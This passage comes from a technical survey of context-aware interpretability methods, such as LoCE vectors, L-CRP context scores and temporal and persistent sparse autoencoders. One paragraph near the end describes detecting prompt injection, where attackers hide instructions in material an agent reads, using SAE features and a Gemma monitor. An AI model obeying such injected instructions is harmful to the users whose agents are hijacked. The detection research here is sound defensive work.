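$G_u$ marks the outline as before, $|G|$ is the number of positions inside it, and $hw$ is the total number of positions. The article presents this expression as a loss to minimise, but it grows as the two masks agree, so a minus sign must be missing. If the cat covers a fifth of the image, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and a perfect mask gives $J$ = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Marking either the whole image or none of it as cat gives 0.16, so there is no advantage in ignoring a small object.

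Training starts with all weights at zero and takes 50 passes. At that starting point the gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla J(0)=\tfrac14\,s(1-s)\,(\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{background}})$$

Here $s$ is the share of the image that the concept covers, and the two averages are the mean activations inside and outside the outline. The fit therefore begins by moving from the average background towards the average cat. The final vector isn't exactly the difference between the two averages, because later steps depend more on positions near the threshold and the optimiser rescales the components. But it's a useful approximation for working out what a LoCE can and can't show.

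### How well the vectors fit

Mikriukov and colleagues tested six networks on 950 objects from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. The table gives the range of results over the five to eight layers they tested in each network. A fit counts as failed if its IoU is zero.

| Network | Mean IoU | Failed fits |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.4–22.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.1–1.2% |
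| EfficientNet | 0.55–0.67 | 0.7–4.5% |
| DETR | 0.66–0.77 | 0.2–1.2% |
| ViT | 0.55–0.69 | 1.2–10.2% |
| SWIN | 0.02–0.65 | 6.7–96.7% |

These scores come from the same image used for the fit, so they measure how well a layer's activations separate this cat from this background and don't show whether the result holds for other cats. Low resolution also causes some failures, since a very small object can vanish when the outline shrinks to 100 by 100 positions. Raising the resolution to 200 by 200 cut the failure rate in YOLOv5's worst layer from 22.2% to 6.5%. SWIN's early layers still did badly at the higher resolution. They compute attention only within small windows, and Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that the parts of an object in different windows have too little in common for a single vector to represent them.

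Even for such a simple model, the initial weights can greatly affect how often fitting fails. In one DETR layer, 96.6% of fits failed when all weights started at one, compared with 1.2% when they started at zero. An analyst who finds no usable vector for a concept in some layer should check whether the initial weights caused the fit to fail before attributing the result to the network.

### From single vectors to sub-concepts and averages

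Mikriukov and colleagues find variants of a concept by grouping its vectors with Ward's method. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and each step merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. The analyst then cuts the resulting tree at some height to get the final clusters. For "car", the clusters in the two object detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR, corresponded to near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had clusters only for near and middle-distance cars, perhaps because they learned from photographs that mostly show one large object. Vectors for "person" formed groups by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing. The number of car variants depends partly on the researchers' judgment, since they chose the cutting height by hand.

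The average of a cluster's vectors represents the sub-concept, and the average of all vectors represents the whole concept:

$$\bar v_Q=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{v\in Q}v$$

Unlike a single LoCE, these averages are meant for new images. Sub-concept averages produced masks about as good as Net2Vec's or slightly better. The overall average did worse than Net2Vec and about as well as the version of Net2Vec with 16 non-zero weights. The comparison probably favors the sub-concepts, because it uses the best-matching one for each image, giving them several attempts and Net2Vec only one. In Schwalbe and colleagues' background tests, the overall average scored slightly higher than Net2Vec, so which of the two does better seems to depend on the data and layers.

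Averaging concept vectors across images does not remove the influence of the background. If each vector is roughly the concept's mean activation minus the background's, the average is the typical concept minus the typical background. For example, averaging the vectors from a hundred images of sheep in meadows still gives "wool minus grass". This is consistent with the earlier finding that averaged vectors showed much the same background effects as Net2Vec's.

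### Do different concepts have different vectors?

Mikriukov and colleagues also clustered the vectors of all concepts together and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. If one cluster holds eight cats and two dogs, and another holds five dogs and five sheep, the purity is (8 + 5)/20 = 0.65. The table gives the average purity at a middle layer, a deep layer and the last layer tested, for 19 categories from MS COCO and 20 from Pascal VOC.

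| Network | COCO, middle | COCO, deep | COCO, last | VOC, middle | VOC, deep | VOC, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| DETR | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| ViT | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| SWIN | – | 0.46 | 0.61 | – | 0.55 | 0.72 |

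In most cases, fewer than half of the vectors match their cluster's main category. Mikriukov and colleagues interpret this as confusion between concepts in the network, but low purity doesn't establish that, because the method includes the background on purpose. Context-sensitive vectors should group cats and dogs on sofas together, which lowers purity even if the network doesn't confuse the two animals.

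Their separation index has a different weakness. It divides the smallest distance between a vector of one concept and a vector of the other by the largest distance between any two vectors in the combined set. Cars, trucks and buses had low separation in all six networks, and so did cats and dogs. But Mikriukov and colleagues found that the dataset labels some vehicles as both a car and a truck. If the two labels have the same outline, their vectors coincide and the index is zero, however far apart the other cars and trucks are.

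"Boat" and "elephant" had low separation in EfficientNet, SWIN and MobileNetV3. The two have little in common except that both often appear near water in these photographs, so the water is the likely reason. A single photograph of an elephant in a river could be enough to cause this.

### Finding a similar concept against a similar background

An analyst can use one image's vector as a query and rank other images by how close their vectors are to it. When the query was a cat next to a monitor, the closest results showed cats next to monitors or laptops. A person with a surfboard returned other surfing scenes. In DETR, a capybara with a person behind it returned other capybaras with people, although capybaras were missing from the networks' training data. However, baseball players returned skiers, which an analyst looking for stadiums would count as a failure.

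With all 3,212 vectors as queries, more than 20% of the nearest neighbours belonged to a different category. Retrieval was usually best at the last layer in the classifiers, but DETR's second encoder layer did better than its sixth. A result counts as correct in these measurements if it has the right category, whatever the background, so a cat on a lawn would be a correct match for the cat next to the monitor.

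The numbers support the claim that similar concepts have similar vectors, but the claim about similar backgrounds rests on selected pictures. Testing the second claim would require labels for the backgrounds as well, and a simpler method for comparison. Ranking images by their average activation, for example, might return images of cats with monitors just as reliably.

### What a change in the vector proves

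Suppose that the first component of an activation measures fluffiness and the second measures how animal-like something is. An image position showing a cat has activation (1, 1). If the cat is on a fluffy sofa with activation (1, 0), only the second component distinguishes the cat from the sofa, so the separating direction is (0, 1). If the cat is next to a short-haired dog with activation (0, 1), only the first component differs, so the separating direction is (1, 0). The two directions are at right angles, even though the cat's activation is the same in both images.

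LoCE can make the difference even larger, because its formula has no offset and its threshold is always a score of zero. The shortest vectors that give the cat a score of 1 and the background a score of −1 are (−1, 2) when the background is the sofa and (2, −1) when it is the dog. Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions.

A different vector therefore doesn't show that the cat activates different features. It may only show that the network could use different features to tell the cat from what is around it. With the approximation from the start of the fit, the two explanations separate. If $c$ is the mean activation of the concept and $b$ that of the background, the change between two images is

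$$v_2-v_1\approx(c_2-c_1)-(b_2-b_1)$$

The first bracket is the change in the cat and the second is the change in the contrast. In the example, these are (0, 0) and (−1, 1), so the contrast accounts for the entire change.

The vector can also stay the same when the cat's activation changes. Suppose a lamp adds 1 to a third component everywhere in the image, including on the cat. Both brackets change by the same amount, so the vector does not change. An analyst who wants to know whether surroundings alter the cat's features should directly compare the activations inside the outline, using the same cat on both backgrounds. This requires no more annotation than the LoCE.

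Mikriukov and colleagues found that small disturbances also change the vector. They added random noise to the images and correlated each vector's weights before and after. With noise of 1% of the largest pixel value, the average correlation was at least 0.95 in five networks, but only 0.79 in SWIN's last layer. With 10% noise, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the layer. A correlation of 0.8 between a cat's vectors on two backgrounds would therefore be strong evidence of a difference only in layers where noise alone lowers the correlation much less.

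As future work, Mikriukov and colleagues propose fitting one vector to the same object on many random backgrounds. This would keep the contrast roughly constant, so differences between two cats' vectors would be easier to attribute to the cats. But it would also lose some of the information that helps find similar scenes.

### Other points at which to bring in the surroundings

LoCE uses the surroundings when fitting the vector, while other methods leave the network's units unchanged and use the image when scoring, splitting, connecting or labeling those units.

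| Approach | What it conditions on | Annotation | Loss of generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCE | The background in one image | An outline of the concept in each image | A single vector is not expected to work on other images |
| Context score | The object class, and what lies outside the object | Outlines or boxes | Each score holds for one feature and one class |
| Splitting a neuron | The earlier neurons that drive it | None, except to name the parts | The parts come from the neuron's strongest examples |
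| Circuits for an image | The neurons most active on that image | None, except to name the circuits | Each set of circuits describes the chosen image or images |
| Gated label | The concepts present in the image | Each listed concept marked present or absent in each image | The label can only use listed concepts |

### Context scores

An object detector may find a frisbee partly because there is a dog next to it. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, present a method called L-CRP for finding the features responsible. It starts with the score of one detection and distributes it backwards through the network. In its basic form, neuron $i$ receives from neuron $j$ in the next layer the relevance

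$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$. If a neuron with relevance 8 receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. To examine one channel, L-CRP blocks the relevance of all other channels in its layer and follows the rest down to the pixels. The result is a heatmap for one channel and one detection.

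The context score of channel $i$ is the share of positive relevance that lies outside the object, averaged over $n$ detections of a class:

$$C_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\sum_{u\notin O_j}a_i^+(u;x_j)}{\sum_u a_i^+(u;x_j)}$$

$O_j$ is the area of the object in image $x_j$, and $a_i^+(u;x_j)$ is the positive relevance of pixel $u$. If 7 of 10 units of positive relevance lie outside the frisbee's bounding box, that image contributes 0.7. Bounding boxes make the score somewhat too low, because the background in their corners is counted as part of the object.

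Tracing relevance back to the pixels avoids a problem with activation maps. At the frisbee's position, a channel may carry information from the dog. A map of the channel's activity would make this information look like part of the frisbee, while the heatmap can trace it to the dog. Activation maps can also overstate the influence of surroundings. A channel for giraffe skin is active on every giraffe in a picture, but the detection of one giraffe depends far less on the others than this activity suggests.

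To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced or blended the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. This change correlated with the L-CRP context scores at 0.55 to 0.80 across four models, compared with 0.50 to 0.71 for scores from activation maps. L-CRP's advantage is clearer in the typical error, which was 0.17, compared with 0.40 for activation maps. But the L-CRP scores and the measured changes both depend on relevance, so the check could miss an error in how the method assigns it.

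Their interventions are more independent evidence. When they painted a dog out of a photograph, the detector YOLOv6 no longer found the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee's logit by about 6% in pictures with both, but had little effect in pictures without a dog. The 6% suggests that dogs usually contribute little to detecting frisbees, and that the frisbee in the edited photograph was a borderline case. Switching off "person" channels affected surfboards more than switching off "surfboard" channels affected people. This is plausible, since 97% of the training images with a surfboard also show a person, while only 5% of those with a person show a surfboard.

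The scores also vary by class. One YOLOv6 channel responds to a wavy texture, which appears in blankets on beds, birds' feathers and the water around boats. The texture is part of the object for a bird but part of the context for a boat. The channel may be detecting the same texture in all three cases, so a change in its context score reflects a change in where the network finds useful evidence, and doesn't show that the feature's meaning has changed.

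### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

A neuron that responds to unrelated things may do so because different groups of earlier neurons drive it. *PURE* (2024) uses this to split one neuron into several "virtual" ones. For each of the images that activate the neuron most, a backward pass calculates how much every neuron in a lower layer contributed. K-means then groups the images by these contributions. In the main example, a neuron splits into one virtual neuron for hairy dogs and another for mazes.

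Suppose that two earlier neurons, one for curly fur and one for parallel walls, contribute (5, 1) and (6, 0) to a later neuron's activation in two dog pictures, and (0, 6) and (1, 5) in two maze pictures. The later neuron's activation is 6 in all four, so its strength can't be used to tell the dogs from the mazes, but the contributions form two groups. Grouping images by these contributions addresses the question that LoCE leaves open. If a cat's activation and everything that drives it are the same on the sofa and next to the dog, the contributions are also the same, and both images fall in the same group.

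However, k-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, even when the neuron has only one meaning. It could also split a single concept that the neuron detects in different ways. For example, a "dog" neuron might depend on ears in pictures taken from the side and on the snout in pictures taken from the front, and the method could split it into two parts that both mean "dog". A split is evidence of different causes, but someone has to look at the images in each group to judge whether the concepts differ too.

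Later work traces entire circuits for a chosen image. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from neurons whose activation on that image is among the top 1% across all images, and work forwards. They connect a neuron to one in the next layer if it passes two tests. One is a sensitivity score, which they compute by setting the first neuron to zero and measuring how far the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls, as a share of the total fall. If three neurons fall by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The other is the overlap between the images that activate the two neurons most:

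$$S_{SF}=\frac{|T_{\text{source}}\cap T_{\text{target}}|}{|T_{\text{source}}|}$$

$T_{\text{source}}$ and $T_{\text{target}}$ are the sets of top images for the two neurons. For a picture of a scoreboard, this procedure found 17 circuits in a ResNet-50 without any outlines. They include one for the clock, one for flags and one for the sky behind the board, so the background has its own circuits.

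The method treats each neuron as a single unit and uses the same set of top images for it whatever the input. Only the sensitivity score depends on the chosen image. Suppose all ten top images of a source neuron show dogs, and the target neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, with three dogs and seven mazes in its top ten. The overlap is at most 0.3, even for a dog picture in which the source strongly drives the target. A strict cut-off would remove this connection, a risk that Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. They use the average overlap in the target layer as the cut-off, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

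The main test switched off all neurons in the circuits found for an image. In ResNet-50, the average logit fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 15.66, and switching off the same number from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The circuits therefore contain neurons that matter for the image. But the starting neurons were among the most active, so a fairer comparison would switch off equally active neurons that the method leaves out. The test also removes all circuits together, so it can't show that each one represents a separate concept.

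### Labels that depend on the image

The most direct way to let a feature's name vary is to restrict it to what is in the picture. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this for features that help a model recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a burning face. The features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of a processing step from its input. The score of concept $j$ as a label for feature $i$ in image $k$ is

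$$\text{Score}(i,j\mid k)=\text{StaticPrior}(i,j)\cdot G_{j,k}$$

Ding and colleagues compute the static prior as a standardised rank correlation between the feature's activation and the concept's presence across many reference images. The gate $G_{j,k}$ is 1 if a language model, GPT-5-nano, classifies the concept as present in image $k$, and 0 otherwise. The ten highest-scoring concepts become the feature's labels.

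If a feature has a prior of 0.6 for "red" and 0.5 for "circle", its label is "red" on a red square and "circle" on a blue circle. The label changes with the image, but the formula doesn't measure whether the feature's meaning changes. The prior is the same for every image, the gate depends only on the picture, and the formula doesn't include the feature's activation on image $k$. On a red circle, both labels remain, with the same scores whether the colour or the shape activates the feature.

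The gate can also hide mistakes. Suppose a feature detects circles, and its prior for "red" comes only from the many red circles in the reference images. If the feature is active on a red square because of the square's rounded corners, the gate removes "circle" and leaves "red". An observer would conclude that the feature had switched to responding to colour, when it was still responding to shape, but wrongly. For a feature that responds to the absence of green, the gate rules out "green" in the very images where its absence matters.

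Human checks support the annotations more than the labels. Annotators found that, on average, 0.68 of the ten concrete words attached to an icon were not visible in it, compared with 8.36 for random lists. The gate therefore seldom passes concepts that are absent from the icon, though this check wouldn't reveal concepts that the language model overlooked. Ding and colleagues also perturbed the features with the greatest influence on the output, and the model became much less confident of the right answer. This shows that the features matter to the output, but not that their labels are correct.

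Computing the prior separately for images with and without a circle could measure the context effect. If the feature follows "red" with a correlation of 0.6 in one group and 0.1 in the other, its response to red depends on whether there is a circle. The gate can't express this, because it can only keep a prior or set it to zero. An even better test would be to change the colour of a single icon while keeping its shape, which is easy because icons are simple.

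### Where things are in the image

The position paper *Concept-based explanations in computer vision* (Lee, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) called for explanations to include spatial context. The methods above do this only to a limited extent. LoCE's formula sums over all positions, so apart from the rescaling, shuffling the activations and the outline in the same way would not change the vector. A cat on a sofa and a cat under it get different vectors only if the network has encoded the arrangement in its activations. A context score measures only whether the evidence lies inside or outside the object, and the gate shows only whether something is in the picture. To explain a decision that depends on the cat being under the sofa, an analyst would need to vary the arrangement while keeping both objects the same.

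## Feature dictionaries that take account of the preceding text

Methods for text can use order more easily than methods for images, because a language model processes tokens in a fixed sequence. Ordinary SAEs encode one activation at a time, so they don't use this order. Since 2025, researchers have built SAEs that compare neighbouring tokens during training, carry features forward from token to token, or encode a whole span of text at once.

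### What the standard objective assumes

Lubana and colleagues argue that the standard SAE loss contains an assumption about time. For a text of $T$ tokens, with $f_t$ short for $f(x_t)$, the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f_t\rVert_1\Big]$$

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the exponential of its negative, which is a product of two parts:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert_2^2}\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda\lVert f_t\rVert_1}$$

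In Bayesian terms, the first part is the probability of the activations given the features. The second is the prior, the probability of the features before the activations are observed. The prior is a product of factors of the same form, one per token, and each factor depends only on that token's features. It therefore treats the features at different tokens as independent draws from one distribution.

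The number of active features depends only on $f_t$, so under this prior it also has the same distribution at every position. Lubana and colleagues describe this as an assumption that the number stays roughly constant. It is strictly constant only in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features for each token. BatchTopK SAEs fix the average over a batch, so with an average of 20 they could use 10 features on early tokens and 30 on late ones. An SAE with a penalty on feature strengths fixes neither the number per token nor the average.

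The loss does not reward a feature for staying active across consecutive tokens. The penalty is $4\lambda$ whether one feature is active with strength 1 on four consecutive tokens or four unrelated features are each active with strength 1 on a different one of those tokens. Shuffling the tokens after the model has processed the training text would not change the loss.

An SAE's input still contains context, because attention has already brought earlier text into $x_t$. The prior also doesn't force the features to be independent when the SAE runs on real text. Similar neighbouring activations will usually have similar features.

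Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how features persist across tokens in ordinary SAEs. Starting from tokens where a feature was active, they tracked the activation's component along that feature's direction over the next tokens. If this component averages 1 over all text, 5 when the feature is active and 3 ten tokens later, then (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or half, of the rise remains. The rise faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from different documents, so part of the persistence came from the continuity of the document. Feature strengths from earlier tokens also helped to reconstruct later activations, but only when the earlier tokens came from the same document. Ordinary SAE features therefore carry context, although the training loss doesn't use this regularity.

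### How far activations depart from the assumptions

Lubana and colleagues found strong evidence that activations are not independent of earlier ones in the text. In their measurements, earlier activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance, while 500 arbitrary directions would cover only about 22% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. The pattern of similarities between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens before it also changed with position in the text, so activations at different positions don't follow one distribution.

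The evidence against a constant number of active features is weaker. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many directions the activations occupy at position $t$ by

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t)=\frac{1}{\sum_i \mu_i(t)^2}$$

where $\mu_i(t)$ is the share of the activations' squared length that lies along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the length is spread evenly over $k$ directions, the result is $k$. This is the number that rose with position in real text but not in the artificial signal, which they made by shuffling the positions within each text.

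But the shares come from many texts at the same position, so a rising estimate may only mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on. For example, if every text activates the same single feature at its first token and one of 50 equally common topic features at its hundredth, the estimate rises from 1 to 50, although each activation has only one active feature.

This gap matters for another result in the same paper. If activations near some point vary in more directions than the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE has to switch to different features for some nearby points. For example, an SAE with two active features can't represent small changes in three directions without switching. Similar activations then get different features, which an analyst could mistake for a change of content. The result is sound, but it depends on how activations vary around a point,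 which the estimate above doesn't measure.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose to remove what the preceding text can account for before applying a sparse code. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, has an attention layer of its own, separate from the attention inside the language model. The current activation $x_t$ supplies the query, and the earlier activations supply the keys and values. The result is a weighted mix of the earlier text, which gives a context direction. Projecting $x_t$ onto this direction gives the predictable part, and an ordinary sparse encoder handles what remains. With $D$ for the dictionary, $z_p$ for the code of the predictable part and $z_n$ for the code of the remainder, which they call the novel part,

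$$z_{n,t}=\sigma\big(D^{\mathsf T}(x_t-Dz_{p,t})\big),\qquad \hat x_t=D(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})$$

The limit on the number of active features applies only to $z_n$, so the prior treats only the novel parts of different tokens as independent.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the context direction is (1, 0). Projecting the activation onto the context direction gives the predictable part, (3, 0), and leaves the novel part, (0, 4), for the sparse code. If the same activation occurred in a text with context direction (0, 1), the predictable part would be (0, 4) and the novel part (3, 0). An ordinary SAE would compute the same features in both cases.

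The method's code depends on more than $x_t$, so it is a context-conditioned representation in the full sense. However, the context changes only how the activation is divided into expected and unexpected parts. The sum is (3, 4) in both texts, and the calculation doesn't show whether the network uses that activation differently. The division also complicates labels, because an inactive novel feature can mean either that the concept is absent or that it was expected. For example, if the second component stands for coffee, its novel feature has strength 4 in the first text and 0 in the second, where earlier text already pointed towards coffee.

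The method uses the current activation to choose the context direction and set the length of the projection, so "predictable" here doesn't mean that the method forecasts the next activation from the past alone.

### What the predictable part captures

On stories, web text and code, the complete method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. Its normalised error was 0.139 on stories and 0.152 on code, while the SAE's was 0.152 and 0.149. A version with only the predictive part had errors of 0.34 to 0.38. In the complete method, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained about 65%. A component that hardly changes from token to token adds length but very little variance, so the 80% mostly reflects a slowly changing background.

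Lubana and colleagues confirmed this by splitting the activations of a story into slowly and quickly changing halves. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictive code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 with the slow half and 0.75 with the fast half. Ordinary SAEs were in between, at 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half.

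In 50 generated stories with clear breaks between events, predictive codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while ordinary SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. Some of this follows from the design, because neighbouring tokens have almost the same past, so a mix of past activations will be similar for both. A running average of raw activations would be a useful comparison, although it would probably blur the breaks between events.

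In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues compared 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat" with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat", so that the same word follows different text. In the first sentence, "old" is the subject and "man" is the verb, but most readers first take "old man" as a phrase. The researchers averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and measured how similar these averages were. For ordinary SAEs, the similarities differed a lot between the two versions, but for the predictive code they hardly differed. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the predictive code represents the possible readings together until the object resolves the ambiguity. But a code that ignored the ambiguity would be just as stable. The activation at "man" also can't contain the final reading, because the model hasn't yet reached "the boat".

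On random walks over a 3 by 3 grid of unrelated words, the predictive code showed the grid clearly, and ordinary SAE codes showed it only in part. Mixing in earlier words can produce this pattern by itself, so an intervention is more informative. Lubana and colleagues replaced the code at the last word with the code of another word on the grid and checked whether the model's next-word predictions shifted to the other word's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine words with the predictive code and for none with ordinary SAEs. For two of the four, the same change in the novel code also worked.

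In 1,000 chat conversations, the predictive code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and followed a much smoother path than the other codes. That could help explain why some factuality readings reverse when the speaker changes, but the experiment didn't include such readings.

### Costs and failures

The predictable part has no limit on how many of its features can be active, so an analyst can't read it as a short list of concepts. About 2,000 dictionary directions contribute to it, although 20 to 30 independent directions account for most of its variation. Lubana and colleagues applied the usual automatic labelling only to the novel part. The labels therefore mostly describe what is new at each token, and the context is visible as a shape or a cluster.

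Training sometimes failed on Llama models. The two parts compete to reconstruct the activation, and the novel part could suddenly do all of the reconstruction while the predictive part contributed nothing. Replacing TopK with BatchTopK solved this, but the novel part dominated again in a layer about four-fifths of the way through Llama. Lubana and colleagues suspect that late layers discard context that is no longer useful, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers well.

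The attention layer is also large, with about 1.07 billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features, according to Luo and colleagues. An ordinary SAE with that many features for Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million. With equal numbers of training tokens and features, they found that Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations less accurately than their own method. They trained on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues, which may have disadvantaged the larger model.

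### Temporal SAEs

A cheaper approach keeps the ordinary encoder and changes only the loss. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, which should stay similar from one token to the next. These have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the other 80% fill in the rest. A contrastive term then aligns the high-level features of neighbouring tokens. For $N$ pairs of neighbours from different places in the data, half of it is

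$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

where $z_t^{(i)}$ lists the high-level features at the current token of pair $i$ and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens.

The denominator prevents the trivial solution of making features the same everywhere. With two pairs, such features give a loss of 0.69, even though neighbours are perfectly similar. Features that are identical within a pair and at right angles across pairs give a loss of 0.31. The loss therefore favours features that are stable within a text and different between texts.

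Bhalla and colleagues used exam questions from 57 subjects to test what the features encode. Simple classifiers used the features at each token to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, or the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary SAEs on the first two tasks, with little or no loss on the third. In Gemma-2-2B, temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two types of ordinary SAE.

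Training a dictionary to capture more information about the text leaves less room for information about the word. When Bhalla and colleagues aligned each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy in identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy for parts of speech fell by 0.10. Giving half of the dictionary to high-level features had a similar effect (+0.09 and −0.08).

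The separation into stable and changing features didn't replicate fully. The table compares smoothness in the original paper with the values Luo and colleagues obtained when they trained Temporal SAEs themselves. The measure is the largest change in a feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower values mean smoother features.

| Model | Trained by | High-level features | Low-level features |
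|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

For Gemma the values agree, but for Pythia they are reversed, so the features meant to be stable changed more than the others. This might be because Luo and colleagues weighted the two reconstruction terms differently from the published formula. An analyst should check the smoothness of a Temporal SAE before treating its first 20% as the slow features.

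Some high-level features stay active after the topic has changed. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Most of the strongest features switched at the boundaries, but some continued into unrelated passages. The encoder reads only the current activation, so that activation must still contain a trace of the earlier topic. Training for stability may have made the features more sensitive to such traces. In these cases, a label like "biology" describes something in the text so far, which may be unrelated to the current sentence.

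Across 30 features, Bhalla and colleagues got a better balance between producing the intended content and keeping the text coherent when they steered with high-level features. Strong steering with ordinary SAE features often made the model repeat a word.

A Temporal SAE uses neighbouring tokens only during training, where they affect which features it learns. Once trained, it gives the same activation the same features in every text. It can make topics easier to find, and the same topic feature can be active on "bank" and on the words around it, but it doesn't show how the topic affects the meaning of "bank".

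### Persistent SAEs

Temporal SAEs fix in advance which features should be slow. Luo and colleagues instead let training decide for each feature. In their Persistent SAE, the encoder computes a strength $a_j^{(t)}$ from the current activation as usual, and a state $h_j^{(t)}$ combines it with the past:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Each feature has its own $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999 (unrelated to the penalty weight in the SAE loss), which is learned along with the other parameters. This adds only one parameter per feature.

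When $\lambda_j$ is 0, a feature with strength 10 at one token and 0 afterwards has states 10, 0 and 0. When $\lambda_j$ is 0.9, its states are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the state takes about 7 tokens to fall by half. When $\lambda_j$ is 0.99, this takes about 69 tokens. A feature with $\lambda_j$ near 1 therefore reacts weakly to any single token and builds up when its evidence recurs, so it suits topics better than individual words.

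Most features became fast during training, and a small number became slow. Luo and colleagues call the top 1% of features by $\lambda_j$ slow and the bottom half fast. Fast features were active relatively often on nouns, and slow features on punctuation and conjunctions. To test what the slow states contain, they joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the current subject. The classifier did nearly as well when its features were chosen by $\lambda_j$, slowest first, as when they were chosen using the subject labels.

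Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs (73% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, the same as BatchTopK), but the decoder uses many more features. About 20 become active at each token, while the state has 400 to 500 non-zero entries, all of which must be considered by anyone who wants to read the whole state. When Luo and colleagues allowed only 20 entries per token, reconstruction stayed within the range of the ordinary SAEs.

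Slow features are also harder to label. In Gemma, automatic explanations scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones. The test used a feature's strength at each token but left out its accumulated state, so it may be a poor measure of features whose meaning depends on that state. Slow features scored very well on smoothness (0.03 in Gemma), but that measure favors them because a running average is smooth by construction.

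The most practical experiment concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions through Gemma-2-2B and trained a classifier to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text, then applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal at first but fell towards chance at later tokens, while slow features kept a clearer signal. The sessions included only failed attacks, so the classifier couldn't rely on harmful actions by the agent.

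Slow states should have some advantage because they retain information from the preceding text, which the ordinary SAE codes in this test don't. A running average of ordinary features would be a fairer comparison. The steering result is harder to explain this way. Changing an activation along directions from slow features had the largest effect on whether Gemma, when asked later, answered that an injection had occurred. Gemma was acting as an outside monitor, so this result doesn't show what would happen in the agent itself.

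The state depends on earlier text, so two identical activations can have different codes. Each feature's state depends only on that feature's own past, though. A "river" feature can remain active until the word "bank" arrives, but it can't change the strength or direction of the "bank" feature, because the model has no term for one feature's effect on another. The reader has to interpret the two together. Since each $\lambda_j$ is fixed, a slow feature also stays active for a while after an abrupt change of subject.

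### Chunk-level SAEs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give up on single tokens. They average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and train an SAE on the averages. They compare three training targets:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of the chunk itself.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document.
- Joint-Chunk does both, using half of the dictionary for the prediction.

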